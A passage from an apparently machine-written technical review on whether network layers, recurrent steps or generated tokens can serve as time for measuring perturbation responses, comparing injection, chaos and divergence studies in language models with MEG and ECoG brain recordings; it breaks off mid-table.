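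However, the projection follows a single direction, so it can't distinguish simple cancellation from cancellation accompanied by growth in other directions. The team's other results suggest that such growth did occur. They injected a vector at layer 2 into one of five sentences, asked the model which one, and converted the final token's state at each layer into a provisional answer. The answer was right in 28% of trials at layer 4, 60% at layer 12 and 72% at layer 20, compared with 20% for guessing. As the injected vector faded, information about where it had been injected built up at a different token. An experimenter who recorded only the injected direction would therefore see the response fade and miss its spread to the final token.

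Injections at later layers had much less effect on the answers. With ten sentences to choose from, the model located a vector of strength 5 injected at layer 2 in 88% of trials (chance is 10%), but it did no better than chance when the injection came at layer 11 or later. Hahami and colleagues attribute this to having too few layers left to turn the signal into an answer, and to attenuation erasing the signal before that can happen. Attenuation is hard to accept as the whole explanation, because a vector injected at layer 20 passes through fewer attenuating layers than one injected at layer 2. Dilution could also explain the drop. The team tested the same range of strengths at every layer, and a vector of length 5 would be 54% of the stream's norm at the start of LLaMA-3.2-1B but only about 0.5% at the end. If the stream in the larger model they tested grows in a similar way, the late injections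 were much weaker relative to it.

### Layers that write against their neighbours

Unperturbed models provide more direct evidence of correction. Patrawala, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other*, compared what each layer adds to the stream over about 100,000 tokens. In five of seven model families, including Llama 3, the additions from neighbouring layers pointed partly in opposite directions, with an average cosine of about −0.2. If both additions are equally long, the second cancels about a fifth of the first. Additions from layers further apart showed no such opposition on average.

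The architecture doesn't produce this pattern automatically. In one model, OLMo 7B, it was absent after 5% of training and began to appear by 21%. Patrawala and colleagues also changed the strength of a layer's addition and found that the next layer adjusted its correction accordingly. Dilution can't explain this adjustment, because dilution involves no reaction to the earlier layer.

The result makes active correction of an injected vector more plausible, but it doesn't fully account for the decay that Hahami and colleagues found. The network may treat a trained layer's additions differently from a vector an experimenter injects. The opposition also comes mainly from the next layer, which would explain a sudden drop after the injection better than a decay over many layers.

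### Small perturbations and large ones

Dilution reduces small and large perturbations by the same proportion, so halving a perturbation halves the effect that remains. If a network barely responds to small perturbations but responds abruptly to larger ones, dilution alone can't explain the difference.

Janiak, Karwowski and colleagues (2024), in *Characterizing stable regions in the residual stream of LLMs*, moved the state after the first layer in 50 small steps from its value for one text to that for another. One pair of texts was "The house at the end of the street was" followed by either "very" or "in". At first the state after the last layer hardly changed, then it jumped, and then it hardly changed again. Across 1,000 pairs of unrelated texts, the jump became sharper with training and with model size. In untrained models the response was close to a straight line. This suggests that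 models learn the flat stretches, which other researchers call activation plateaus.

Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim (2026), in *Evidence for feature-specific error correction in LLMs*, asked whether the plateaus are equally wide in all directions. They rotated the state at layer 2 by a growing angle without changing its length, and measured how far the state at the second-to-last layer moved. They defined the edge of the plateau as the angle at which this movement passes a threshold. They theorize that a network that packs many concepts into few dimensions has to suppress the resulting interference while still responding to each concept. It should therefore react at a smaller angle to a perturbation along a single concept, such as wealth or gender, than to one along a mixture of two.

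They express this as an exponent p. If two directions are equally sensitive, the sine of the angle needed for an even mixture is larger than for either direction alone by a factor of

$$2^{\,1/2 - 1/p}.$$

For p = 2 the factor is 1, so mixtures have no disadvantage. Concept directions had a median p of 2.30 in Gemma-2-9B, with similar results in five other models, while random directions stayed close to 2. The effect is consistent but small, since the factor is only about 1.05 at p = 2.3. Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim argue, however, that their concept directions are imperfect and that the true exponent is probably higher. They also mention other explanations for the plateaus, including two in which the network does more than dilute the perturbation: the model may have learned a general robustness, or a mechanism may move unusual states back towards usual ones.

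These curves plot the response at one late layer against perturbation size, so they aren't time courses. Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim cite earlier work in which plateaus became more pronounced as more layers separated the perturbation from the measurement, which fits gradual correction. But a flat curve doesn't prove that a perturbation shrank. For wealth and gender in Gemma-2-9B, the threshold was a distance of about 139, and a difference could look negligible on that scale yet still be larger than it was at layer 2. To rule this out, an experimenter would have to compare the distances at the two layers, as in the formula from Hu and colleagues.

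Even that comparison doesn't show whether a perturbation matters. Hu and colleagues reworded multiple-choice questions and measured the difference between the original and reworded runs across a few layers of Qwen3-32B. When the new wording turned a right answer into a wrong one, the extra growth was mostly sideways. Replacing the sideways part with another of the same length could change the answer, even though q, ρ and the total length stayed the same.

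### Where the response is largest and where repair works

Labiosa, Buff and colleagues (2026), in *Sensitivity, Causality, and Repair Dissociate*, perturbed the text itself with errors such as typos, scanning errors and homophones. At each layer they measured divergence as 1 minus the cosine between the model's average states for the clean and the corrupted text. In Phi-3.5 and Gemma-2-9B, the divergence was large near the input, and between 21% and 60% of it had disappeared by the last layer. In Llama-3-8B, Mistral and Qwen2.5-7B, it grew with depth, and almost none of it disappeared for every type of error except homophones.

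Because the measure depends only on direction, dilution might explain part of the decline in the first two models. Dilution would have reduced the growth in the other three, so the difference there must have grown faster than the stream. Llama-3-8B is also closely related to the model in which displaced states and injected vectors seemed to fade. Unlike with an injected vector, every layer can still read a typo's effects at the affected tokens, so fading over depth may depend as much on the kind of perturbation as on the model.

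The team then replaced the state at one layer of the corrupted run with the state from the clean run, and counted how many wrong answers this corrected. The repair worked best at early layers, from 1 to 8 in Phi-3.5 and at layer 1 in Llama-3-8B. Across layers, repair success was negatively correlated with the divergence, at −0.72 to −0.88. Only these two of the five models passed the team's reliability check for the correlation, and neighbouring layers are so similar that each correlation rests on the equivalent of three to five independent observations. The exact values therefore mean little, but the results don't support the assumption that repair works best where the divergence is largest.

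One likely reason is that an early repair stops the error before later layers can build on it. The key-value cache may also contribute, because a repair at layer 20 leaves the cached results of the layers below it corrupted, and each new token in a long answer can attend to them. A dense group of 1s in the late layers of a response matrix therefore shows where a perturbation has become large, not necessarily where it did its damage.

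### Depth and the five properties of milliseconds

Depth largely satisfies the first property, that the channels are the same at every step. Token positions stay the same across layers. The 4,096 coordinates could change roles from layer to layer, but Fernando and Guitchounts found that the values of most coordinates are strongly correlated between successive sublayers, with correlations above 0.8 even in the earliest layers.

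It fails on the second because every layer of an ordinary transformer has its own weights. A response that shrinks after a pulse at layer 12 might have grown after a pulse at layer 20. Showing that the network damps perturbations therefore requires pulses at many layers, and Fernando and Guitchounts tested five.

Activation values can return to earlier levels as they pass through the layers, but a wave can't leave one position, excite another and come back, because influence never moves to a lower layer or an earlier token. When Fernando and Guitchounts plotted each coordinate's value against its rate of change over the layers, the curve made 10.7 full turns on average, or one every six sublayers. With the layers in random order, it made about none. This is good evidence that layer order matters, but the turns come from a chain of different layers, without feedback.

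The length of a step is independent of the response, as it should be, because every pass goes through the same number of layers. An experimenter must still choose whether to count 32 layers or 64 sublayers, which is similar to choosing a sampling rate. The sublayers are also uneven, because MLPs move the residual stream further than attention does.

Layer depth gives a cleaner baseline than a brain recording, but it is worse for showing when the response ends. Below the perturbed layer, the two runs are identical, so the baseline is exactly zero. The record stops at the last layer whether or not the response has ended, and in the three models with growing divergence, the response was still large by the end of the network. The last layer is also a poor place to check whether the response has ended because it behaves atypically, and Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim avoid it for that reason.

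### Layers as steps of a differential equation

The best case for treating depth as time starts from the form of the residual stream. A differential equation dh/dt = f(h, t) specifies how fast a state changes at each moment. To solve it on a computer, the simplest approach is Euler's method, which moves forward in steps of length Δ:

$$h(t+\Delta) = h(t) + \Delta\, f(h(t), t).$$

With Δ = 1, this is the rule by which each layer adds its result to the stream. *Residual networks classify inputs based on their neural transient dynamics* (Lagzi, 2018) treats residual networks this way. The input is the starting state, and each layer is a sample of the state a moment later. Because the layers have different weights, the rule changes over time. Such a system still has a well-defined time course, so the second property is less of an obstacle than it first appears. However, a response may fade because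 of how the rule changes from layer to layer.

Euler's method approximates a smooth path only if the steps are short. Two successive short steps on a smooth path point in almost the same direction, so their cosine should be close to 1. In most of the model families that Patrawala and colleagues tested, it was about −0.2, which means the path partly doubles back on itself, especially in the first two-thirds of the layers. Researchers also can't check the approximation by halving the step, because a trained transformer has no weights for a layer between layers 3 and 4. There is little sign of an underlying continuous process, but depth can still order the events of a forward pass, because a process made of discrete steps also has a time course.

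Lagzi's own networks were much smaller and classified handwritten digits. One had 15 layers that all used the same weights, so Lagzi could run it for 1,000 layers without retraining. For the digits 0, 2 and 3, the state still had not settled at layer 1,000. It had one unstable direction, with a growth rate of about 0.02 per layer. At that rate, a small disturbance takes about 35 layers to double, more than twice the network's trained depth. Over the original 15 layers it would grow by only about a third, so a recording of those layers would show only the start of its growth. With shared weights, an experimenter can add layers until it becomes clear whether a response grows or dies out, but Llama 3.1 8B can't be extended this way beyond its 32 layers.

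## Do layers and recurrent steps match the brain's latencies?

Brain recordings offer an independent check on the choice of time axis. If each layer of a network resembled the brain at a different time, an experimenter would have some reason to use layers in place of milliseconds. Neuroscientists have looked for such a match in recordings of people viewing pictures or listening to speech.

Layers and recurrent steps could match the brain's latencies in three ways. Later layers or steps may resemble later brain activity, and the evidence for this is fairly good. Each step may also correspond to a fixed number of milliseconds, but the evidence for this is weak. Finally, a perturbation may spread through the network the way a pulse spreads through the cortex, which the experiments don't test.

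### Image networks and the first 160 milliseconds

Cichy, Khosla and colleagues (2016), in *Comparison of deep neural networks to spatio-temporal cortical dynamics*, compared an eight-layer image-recognition network with magnetoencephalography (MEG) recordings, which measure the brain's magnetic fields from outside the head. Fifteen volunteers looked at 118 photographs of everyday objects. Sensors and network units can't be compared one to one, so for every pair of photographs the team measured how differently the brain responded to the two at each millisecond, and how differently each layer responded. The more closely these differences agree across pairs, the better the layer matches the brain at that moment. A layer's latency is the time of its best match.

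The latencies fell between about 100 and 160 ms. Across all eight layers, layer number and latency correlated at 0.35. The correlation was weak and negative for the first four layers and strongly positive for the last four, so only the upper half of the network matched the order of the brain's responses.

In an untrained copy of the network, with random weights, the correlation between layer depth and brain latency was −0.6, meaning that deeper layers matched earlier brain activity. This copy still computes layer 1 first and layer 8 last, as the trained network does, so the order of computation can't produce the alignment without training. A network trained to recognize scenes reached 0.44, while one trained on photographs with randomly assigned labels showed no relationship (−0.01). The team measured an order of content, from simple features to object categories, that a trained network builds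 up layer by layer.

Later studies of vision give mixed results. *Shared spatiotemporal category representations in biological and artificial deep neural networks* (Greene and Hansen, 2018) used scalp voltages and found that early layers best explained the first 200 ms at every electrode. But early layers also best explained the later activity at most electrodes. The last layers became the best match only over the right occipito-temporal region, towards the back of the head. *Disentangling the Factors of Convergence between Brains and Computer Vision Models* (2025) reports a much closer relationship for DINOv3, a recent image model, with a correlation of 0.96 between layer and the time of the best MEG fit.

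The DINOv3 study also found that the lowest layers best predicted activity in the primary visual cortex, while the highest layers best predicted activity in areas such as the prefrontal cortex. A layer therefore corresponds to a brain area as well as to a moment in time. This makes it harder to choose the axes of a response matrix. If moving up a layer resembles moving to the next brain area, it is as reasonable to treat layers as the channels as it is to treat them as the time axis.

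### Language models and the lag after a word

The language results separate place from time better. In *Temporal structure of natural language processing in the human brain*, Goldstein, Ham and colleagues (2025) recorded from electrodes on the surface of the brain in nine epilepsy patients as they listened to a 30-minute podcast. Seven of the patients had electrodes in the areas of interest. The team also gave the podcast's transcript to GPT-2 XL, an older language model with 48 layers. They reduced each layer's vector for each word to 50 numbers, then fitted a linear model to predict the signal at an electrode from those numbers. They repeated this for lags from two seconds before the start of the word to two seconds after it, and noted the lag at which each layer predicted best.

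The main results concern the 1,709 words that GPT-2 XL predicted correctly.

| Brain area | Electrodes | Correlation of layer with best lag |
|---|---|---|
| Middle superior temporal gyrus, near the auditory cortex | 28 | No clear order |
| Anterior superior temporal gyrus | 13 | 0.92 |
| Inferior frontal gyrus, which includes Broca's area | 46 | 0.85 |
| Temporal pole | 6 | 0.93 |

This analysis compares all 48 layers with the same patch of cortex, and later layers match it at later times. This is closer to what a time axis requires, because the channel is fixed while the time varies. The 48 layers aren't independent observations, but the relationship also held in a statistical model that allowed for differences between electrodes and patients.

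A simpler explanation is that early layers mostly represent the previous word, late layers mostly represent the current word, and the layers between them represent a blend of the two. Goldstein and colleagues tested this with 10,000 sets of artificial layers, made by blending the vectors of the first and last layers. The real layers gave significantly higher correlations than the artificial ones. A hand-built sequence from speech sounds through word parts and grammar to meaning gave no reliable order.

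Llama 2, with 32 layers, reproduced the result. *Scaling and context steer LLMs along the same computational path* (2025) tests other architectures, sizes and context lengths against MEG from people who listened to ten hours of audiobooks, and finds that the match depends on model size and context. Small models also run their layers in order, so this finding, like the one from the untrained image network, suggests that order alone does not produce the match. Goldstein and colleagues' *Author Correction* (2026) replaced incorrectly rendered plots of the four brain areas and did not change the results.

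The lags don't provide a conversion from layers to milliseconds. In the temporal pole, the best lag moved across the layers from about 100 ms before the word began to about 400 ms after it, or roughly 11 ms for each of the 47 gaps between layers. In the anterior superior temporal gyrus, the same layers covered a significantly shorter span. The figure would also differ for another model. If Llama 2's layers covered the same half second, each gap would be about 16 ms.

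The negative lag is also a problem, because layer 1 best matched brain activity from before the word arrived, and it can't begin to process a word until then. Goldstein and colleagues suggest that the patients were anticipating the word, or that the layer's vector still reflected earlier context. Either way, the lag isn't simply the time the brain needs to carry out that layer's computation.

### Activity that comes back

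Unlike a feedforward network, the visual cortex also sends activity backwards. According to *Recurrent issues with deep neural network models of visual recognition*, every feedforward connection in the ventral stream, the chain of areas that recognizes objects, runs alongside one or more other connections. These are either lateral (staying within an area) or top-down (leading back to an earlier area).

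Kietzmann, Spoerer and colleagues (2019), in *Recurrence is required to capture the representational dynamics*, looked for signs of this traffic in MEG recordings of 15 people who viewed 92 images. They followed the distinction between animate and inanimate objects through the ventral stream. The distinction peaked in the high-level areas about 160 ms after the image appeared and vanished at about 200 ms. It then peaked in the intermediate areas at about 260 ms and reappeared more weakly in the high-level ones. The image stayed on the screen for 500 ms, so its removal can't explain the disappearance. No ordering by layer could reproduce this sequence, because each layer appears in the order only once.

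The team then trained networks to reproduce the recorded time courses. Some were recurrent, with lateral and top-down connections. Others were feedforward, except that their units could build up activity over time. The team tested both kinds on held-out images and recordings. They correlated the average difference between images in the network with that in the brain, moment by moment.

| | Recurrent | Feedforward with build-up |
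|---|---|---|
| Early visual areas | 0.95 | 0.83 |
| Intermediate areas | 0.93 | 0.59 |
| High-level areas | 0.97 | 0.47 |

The gap widens towards the high-level areas, and the two kinds of network had about the same number of weights. This is strong evidence that the visual response needs recurrence, but weaker evidence that recurrent steps naturally correspond to milliseconds, because the networks learned to imitate the time course. Kietzmann and colleagues also set the steps so that a signal took 10 ms to pass from one of the three groups of areas to the next.

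Recurrence also complicates the feedforward results. *Recurrence affects the geometry of visual representations across the ventral visual stream* reports a backward-masking experiment, in which a second image shown soon after the first disrupts recurrent processing. Recurrence affected early visual cortex from about 100 ms and an intermediate area at about 175 and 300 ms. The latencies that Cichy and colleagues found for their feedforward network, from 100 to 160 ms, therefore fall in a period when recurrent processing has already begun in the brain.

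### Two ways to unroll the same network

Software usually runs a recurrent network by unrolling it. *Going in circles is the way forward* (2020) describes the result as a deep feedforward network in which many connections are exact copies of one another. The modeller has to choose how much happens in one step. Spoerer, Kietzmann and colleagues (2020), in *Recurrent neural networks can explain flexible trading of speed and accuracy*, call the two common conventions engineering time and biological time.

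In engineering time, feedforward connections take no time and recurrent ones take one step, so a signal crosses all the layers within a single step. In biological time, every connection takes one step. Write s_n(t) for the state of layer n at step t, and m for a higher layer that sends feedback to layer n. The two update rules are

$$\text{engineering:}\quad s_n(t) = F_n\big(s_{n-1}(t),\; s_n(t-1),\; s_m(t-1)\big)$$

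$$\text{biological:}\quad s_n(t) = F_n\big(s_{n-1}(t-1),\; s_n(t-1),\; s_m(t-1)\big)$$

They differ only in the time index of the layer below.

An example network has three layers in a row, with one feedback connection from layer 3 to layer 1. Each feedforward connection passes on the full value it receives, and the feedback connection passes on half. A pulse of size 1 reaches layer 1 at step 0, and the network receives no other input.

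| | Step 0 | Step 1 | Step 2 | Step 3 | Step 4 | Step 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Engineering time, layer 1 | 1 | 1/2 | 1/4 | 1/8 | 1/16 | 1/32 |
| Engineering time, layer 2 | 1 | 1/2 | 1/4 | 1/8 | 1/16 | 1/32 |
| Engineering time, layer 3 | 1 | 1/2 | 1/4 | 1/8 | 1/16 | 1/32 |
| Biological time, layer 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1/2 | 0 | 0 |
| Biological time, layer 2 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1/2 | 0 |
| Biological time, layer 3 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1/2 |

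Both halves of the table use the same weights and pulse. In engineering time, the response appears in every layer at once and halves at every step. In biological time, it travels from layer to layer, returns to layer 1 at step 3, and takes three steps to halve. If both conventions count a step as 10 ms, the signal returns to layer 1 after 10 ms in engineering time and 30 ms in biological time.

Setting every value above zero to 1 also changes the PCI score. The engineering matrix becomes all 1s, so its PCI is undefined. The biological matrix, read column by column, splits into five phrases and has a PCI of 1.26.

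In this small network, the two conventions differ only in timing, and every value passes through the same connections in the same order. If layer 2 also has a lateral connection to itself, the same weights could give different outputs under the two conventions. In engineering time, the lateral and feedback signals both reach layer 2 at step 1. In biological time, the lateral signal first arrives at step 2 and the feedback signal at step 4. A unit that responds only when two inputs coincide could therefore fire under one convention but not the other.

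A programmer can avoid this by making feedback take more steps. Kietzmann and colleagues define every connection as one step, but they point out that it is easier to program feedforward connections as instantaneous, lateral ones as one step and top-down ones as two. The two versions compute the same thing as long as recurrent signals don't affect a layer before the feedforward signal reaches it. The conversion subtracts each layer's number from its step count. In the three-layer example, the feedback skips a layer, so it would have to take three steps. All three layers would then respond at step 0, fall silent for two steps and respond again at step 3. A plot of this version would show all the layers responding at once, repeatedly, whereas a plot of the version with one-step connections would show activity moving from layer to layer.

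Nayebi, Bear and colleagues (2018) argue against instantaneous sweeps on biological grounds in *Task-Driven Convolutional Recurrent Models of the Visual System*. A signal takes about 10 ms to pass from one visual area to the next and 70 to 100 ms to reach the top of the ventral stream. Recurrent activity unfolds over 100 to 200 ms, so the first sweep takes up a large part of the period of interest. They therefore let every connection take one 10 ms step.

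Their networks were trained only to recognize objects, yet they predicted the changing activity of neurons in the primate visual system at a resolution of 10 ms better than feedforward networks did. This is the best evidence that durations can match, because these networks weren't trained to match the brain's timing, as those of Kietzmann and colleagues were. But the 10 ms figure came from measurements of the brain and couldn't have been derived from the network alone. *Bridging the Gaps Between Residual Learning, Recurrent Neural Networks and Visual Cortex* (2016) also assigns one step to every transition but estimates that a step lasts 20 to 50 ms. Ten steps would last 100 ms by the first estimate and 200 to 500 ms by the second.

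### Steps and reaction times

Spoerer and colleagues compared recurrent steps with behaviour instead of brain activity. Twenty people saw 96 photographs and pressed a key as quickly as possible to say whether each object was animate. The recurrent network had seven layers with lateral connections but no top-down ones, and it produced a classification after each of eight steps. The team defined the network's reaction time as the number of steps it needed to reach a set level of certainty. They chose the level that gave the best correlation with human reaction times, then tested it on a person and a photograph left out of the fit.

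The experiment also tested feedforward networks, reading out their decisions at eight depths, so it compared depth and recurrent steps directly as measures of time. A recurrent network trained on ecoset, an image collection meant to reflect what people see in daily life, predicted human reaction times better than every feedforward network. The same recurrent design trained on ImageNet, the standard collection, predicted them better than all but two of the feedforward networks. One of those two was a deeper network trained on ecoset, so the choice of training images may matter as well as the recurrence. No network predicted a person's reaction times as well as the average of the other people's times did.

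The most informative comparison is with an unrolled control, a feedforward network with the same sequence of operations but separate weights for every step. It predicted reaction times less well than the recurrent network trained on the same ImageNet images, despite having 212.7 million weights to the recurrent network's 28.9 million. The number and order of operations can't explain the difference, because they were identical. Repeating the same rule at each step, the second of the five properties that milliseconds provide, seems to help. The recurrent network's rule wasn't perfectly constant, because the network normalized its activity separately at each step, but this involved only about 60,000 weights.

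These results concern which pictures take longer. They don't determine how long a step lasts, because a correlation stays the same when all the times are stretched or shifted. For example, if each connection takes 10 ms and each step is a full sweep that finishes before the next begins, the eight outputs arrive 70 ms apart, the last at 560 ms. If the layers instead work in parallel, as in biological time, the first output arrives at 70 ms and the rest follow every 10 ms, ending at 140 ms. Both sets of times correlate equally well with the human data. Human reaction times also include the time needed to press a key, which has no counterpart in the network.

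### Whether a pulse would spread in the same way

All these comparisons use ordinary pictures and words, but a magnetic pulse can push activity into patterns that no picture produces. Suppose two networks each have a state with two coordinates, and pictures change only the first. At every step, both networks halve the first coordinate, but one halves the second while the other doubles it. Every picture produces the same activity in both networks, so they match the MEG data equally well, but a pulse along the second coordinate fades in one and grows in the other.

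The measures also discard information about strength. Kietzmann and colleagues compared the brain's activity patterns by correlation, which doesn't change if the whole pattern becomes weaker. A network can therefore closely match the brain in how its responses to different images differ from one another, even if those responses fade much faster or slower than the brain's.

Kietzmann and colleagues came closest to a perturbation experiment with what they call virtual cooling, after the practice of chilling a patch of cortex to silence it. They switched off growing proportions of the lateral or top-down connections in their trained networks. The networks then predicted the brain's time courses less well, although the predictions for the high-level areas depended less on top-down connections. So the recurrent connections contribute to the match. But cooling weakens connections for the whole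 run, while a pulse changes activity briefly and leaves the connections unchanged. The team also cooled only the networks, so there was no corresponding change in the brain to compare.

A direct test would require MEG and magnetic stimulation in the same people. An experimenter could fit a recurrent network to a volunteer's MEG responses to pictures, add a brief pulse to one layer, and check whether the network's response spreads and fades at the latencies recorded after a magnetic pulse to the corresponding brain area.

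## Generated tokens as time: nearby runs that diverge

A language model uses the same weights to generate every token, so with tokens as the time axis, an experimenter can follow an evoked response for hundreds of steps under the same rule. A forward pass has only a few dozen layers, each with different weights. But the model chooses a token at the end of every step, and a small change either leaves that choice the same or results in a different token, so a response across tokens rarely grows or fades smoothly.

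### Two runs from almost the same prompt

Jaca, Török and Benedek (2026), in *Chaos in reason*, looked for signs of chaos in text generation. A chaotic system follows fixed rules with no element of chance, yet two copies that start almost alike soon behave differently. The usual measure is the Lyapunov exponent λ, the average exponential rate, per step, at which two nearby states separate or converge. If δ(t) is the gap between the two states after t steps, then

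$$\|\delta(t)\| \approx \|\delta(0)\|\,e^{\lambda t}.$$

The gap doubles about every seven steps when λ = 0.1 and halves in the same time when λ = −0.1, so a negative exponent describes a response that fades. The formula holds only while the gap is small. A network's states stay within a limited region, so a growing gap eventually levels off, and the exponent must be measured from the steps before it does.

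Jaca and colleagues used DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B, a small reasoning model with 28 layers and 1,536 numbers in each state. The prompts asked for long answers, such as a review of propulsion systems for interstellar travel. The researchers added a random vector of fixed length to the prompt's embeddings and had the model always take the most probable next token, so neither run involved chance. They then tracked the difference between the runs' states from token to token, using the newest token's state at a fixed layer, and from layer to layer, using a single token's state within one forward pass.

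The perturbations had a length of 0.00035 or 0.0004. A much larger perturbation could have changed the first token, which would be like comparing two different prompts. Rounding would erase a much smaller one, because the software stored numbers at half precision, where values between 0.5 and 1 are about 0.0005 apart. Jaca and colleagues write that a perturbation has to exceed this spacing, but theirs were slightly below it. The two figures aren't directly comparable, since one is the length of a vector of embeddings and the other is the spacing of single activation values. Still, some of the smallest differences they followed may have come from rounding.

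### Hidden until a token changes

In about 90% of the pairs, both runs first generated the same text. They differed only in their hidden states, and this difference sometimes shrank, making the exponent over this period negative. Then the runs generated different tokens at one position. From there, each run processed a different text, and the distance between them jumped and soon levelled off. The remaining pairs followed various other patterns.

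Jaca and colleagues give no value for the exponent. They fitted exponential curves to the early part of each divergence, but the fits were mostly poor, and they conclude that the exponent can't be estimated robustly when the output consists of separate tokens. They suggest using the first-divergence time instead, the number of tokens until the two runs first produce different tokens.

The jump comes so late because a small perturbation changes the text only when the two best candidates for the next token have nearly equal scores. Suppose their scores are 5.00 and 4.90, and the perturbation adds 0.03 to the second. The first still scores higher, so the text stays the same. If the top two scores twenty tokens later are 3.00 and 2.98, the same 0.03 reverses their order, even though the hidden difference hasn't grown.

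If one position in 200 is this close, half of all pairs will diverge within 138 tokens even if the hidden difference stays constant. The jump therefore doesn't establish chaos, which requires the hidden difference to grow. Jaca and colleagues believe it does grow, as attention passes it from token to token until it is large enough to change a token. They may be right, but a distance that shrinks before the jump fits the simpler account at least as well.

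Perturbations of different sizes could distinguish the two explanations. If the difference grows exponentially at 0.1 per step, a perturbation a tenth as large takes 23 more tokens to reach the same size. If the difference stays constant, about a tenth as many choices will be close enough for the smaller perturbation to reverse, so the typical wait for a reversal should rise from 138 tokens to nearly 1,400.

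In either case, the delay before the jump depends on where the text contains a close choice. A late response in the cortex usually means that activity had further to travel or more connections to pass through, whereas a late jump in a language model may only mean that the preceding words were easy to predict.

### The same difference across layers

Within a single forward pass, the model doesn't choose any tokens, and the response is much smoother. Jaca and colleagues perturbed a single token and found that the difference from the unperturbed run grew rapidly in the first few layers, stayed level through the middle of the network and shrank in the last layers. In the middle layers, the difference was almost exactly proportional to the size of the perturbation. Phi-4-mini-instruct, a 3.8-billion-parameter model, showed the same pattern.

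Jaca and colleagues also calculated how each part of a layer responds to a very small change in its input. Attention and the MLP can both amplify the change, while the normalization before them limits this amplification. The residual connection passes on whatever change the other parts leave. The curve shows the length of the difference itself, not its size relative to the residual stream, so dilution can't explain the fall in the last layers. They attribute the fall to the model settling on its next token.

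The response rises, levels off and falls across layers, but across generated tokens it stays nearly invisible and then jumps. The layer curve repeats at every token step. The response can continue after that curve falls, because even a weak difference at the top of the network can change which token is chosen when two are nearly tied, and the difference is then larger than at any earlier point.

### A pulse that stays in the cache

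A magnetic pulse ends long before the cortex stops responding to it, but a perturbed prompt can keep acting as a stimulus during generation because the key-value cache keeps results computed from the altered embeddings. An apparently lasting response may therefore occur because the stimulus is still present.

Jaca and colleagues tested this by limiting how many positions each layer could read.

| Attention window | What happened to the two runs |
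|---|---|
| 1 position | Never diverged, because no token could read another |
| Very small | Diverged almost at once |
| Intermediate | Never diverged |
| Large | Diverged consistently, but after a delay |

In their explanation, the wider context of an intermediate window weakens the perturbation at first, and the window then fills with identical tokens as it moves past the prompt. As in the four-layer example, the layers can relay the perturbation further than one window. With 28 layers and a window of 16 positions, the limit is 28 × 15 = 420 positions beyond the prompt. If both runs have generated the same text up to that point, their later states are identical and the response is over.

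A model that can read its whole context never reaches such a point. Only the cache and the text carry information from one token to the next, so restoring the unperturbed cache after one token to shorten the stimulus would also erase the response, unless the response had already changed a token.

### Comparing runs after their texts differ

Once the runs have chosen different tokens, position 50 may hold "fuel" in one and "the" in the other. The distance between the two states then mostly reflects the difference between those words, and any two texts would produce a similar distance.

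This could seriously distort a PCI measurement. Suppose the two runs match for the first half of a recording and then differ, with an irregular half of the channels passing the significance threshold at each token. A quarter of the matrix then consists of 1s, which gives an entropy of 0.811. Only half of the matrix is hard to compress, so for a long recording the score approaches 0.5 / 0.811 ≈ 0.62. That is within the range Casali and colleagues found in awake people, and here two different texts are enough to produce it. A fair baseline would therefore include pairs of unperturbed runs that produced different texts.

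Jaca and colleagues compared diverged runs with several distances that don't require position 50 to match position 50.

- Dynamic time warping pairs the states of the two runs in order, but lets one state pair with several in the other run. It chooses the pairing with the smallest total distance.
- The discrete Fréchet distance allows the same pairings, but chooses the one whose largest single distance is smallest.
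- The Hausdorff distance ignores order. It finds the nearest state in the other run for every state in either run, and reports the largest of these distances.
- A fourth measure never compares the runs state by state. It records how similar each moment of a run is to every other moment of the same run, then correlates the two resulting patterns.

The first three behave differently even on very short sequences. Suppose the unperturbed run passes through the states 3, 1, 4, 2. One perturbed run stays at 3 for an extra step and then continues as before (3, 3, 1, 4, 2). Another visits the states in reverse (2, 4, 1, 3).

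| Distance from 3, 1, 4, 2 | Delayed run | Reversed run |
|---|---|---|
| Position by position, summed over the first four | 7 | 8 |
| Dynamic time warping | 0 | 4 |
| Discrete Fréchet | 0 | 1 |
| Hausdorff | 0 | 0 |

A position-by-position comparison treats a one-step delay as almost as large a change as a complete reversal. The flexible measures remove the delay, which is useful if an extra word shouldn't count as a difference. But they can also stretch or shorten the steps within a response, and in an experiment about timing, the delay may be the finding. Jaca and colleagues limit this by applying the measures within short windows that move along both runs together, so the measures can compensate for a few extra words but not an extra paragraph.

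They also used a separate model to turn each sentence of the output into a vector, then compared the runs sentence by sentence. The jump became a more gradual rise on this coarser time axis, because a sentence vector averages over many tokens.

Forcing both runs to read the same tokens is often cleaner, because any remaining difference then comes from the altered states. The experimenter also needs a free run, in which the model reads the tokens it generates, to find out what token feedback adds.

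### Feeding back probabilities instead of one token

Jones (2026), in *Chaos and bifurcations in continuous language-model feedback*, studied a loop in which small differences don't have to wait for a token to change. In place of the chosen token's embedding, the model receives an average of all the embeddings in its vocabulary, weighted by their probabilities:

$$x_{t+1} = \sum_i p_i(x_t)\, e_i, \qquad p(x_t) = \mathrm{softmax}\big(z(x_t)/T\big).$$

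Here e_i is the embedding of token i and z holds the model's scores for all tokens. The softmax function turns these scores into probabilities, and the temperature T controls how even the probabilities are.

If only two tokens compete, with probabilities p and 1 − p, a small change Δ in the gap between their scores moves the next input by

$$\frac{p(1-p)}{T}\,\Delta\,(e_1 - e_2).$$

With T = 1 and the change of 0.03 from the earlier example, the input moves by 0.75% of the distance between the two embeddings if the tokens are equally likely, and by 0.03% if one has a probability of 99%. Ordinary token feedback would either leave the input unchanged or move it the whole distance.

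Jones also kept the prompt fixed and gave the model only the latest fed-back vector, always at the same position, so text did not accumulate as it does in ordinary generation. For Qwen2.5-0.5B-Instruct, the state was therefore 896 numbers, and every step applied the same rule. Jones varied the temperature and also steered the model by adding a fixed vector to the activations at one layer.

This setup allows a proper measurement of the Lyapunov exponent. Jones ran a second copy at a distance of one millionth and returned it to that distance after every step, so the gap could never level off. Jones counted a setting as chaotic if the exponent was above 0.001 and the states showed no repeating cycle. In one region of temperatures and steering strengths, 30% of the settings met both criteria, and 74% of a random sample of these were still chaotic after 100,000 steps.

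The most useful case for defining a time course is one in which the chaos is not visible in the text. With a steering vector derived from hostile sentences, the most probable token followed the same seven-token cycle throughout 2,000 steps, but the probabilities never repeated. At the last position of the cycle, the most probable token's probability varied between 0.235 and 0.254. The exponent was 0.091 per token, and its size depends on what counts as a step.

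| Step | Lyapunov exponent | Growth of a small difference per step |
|---|---|---|
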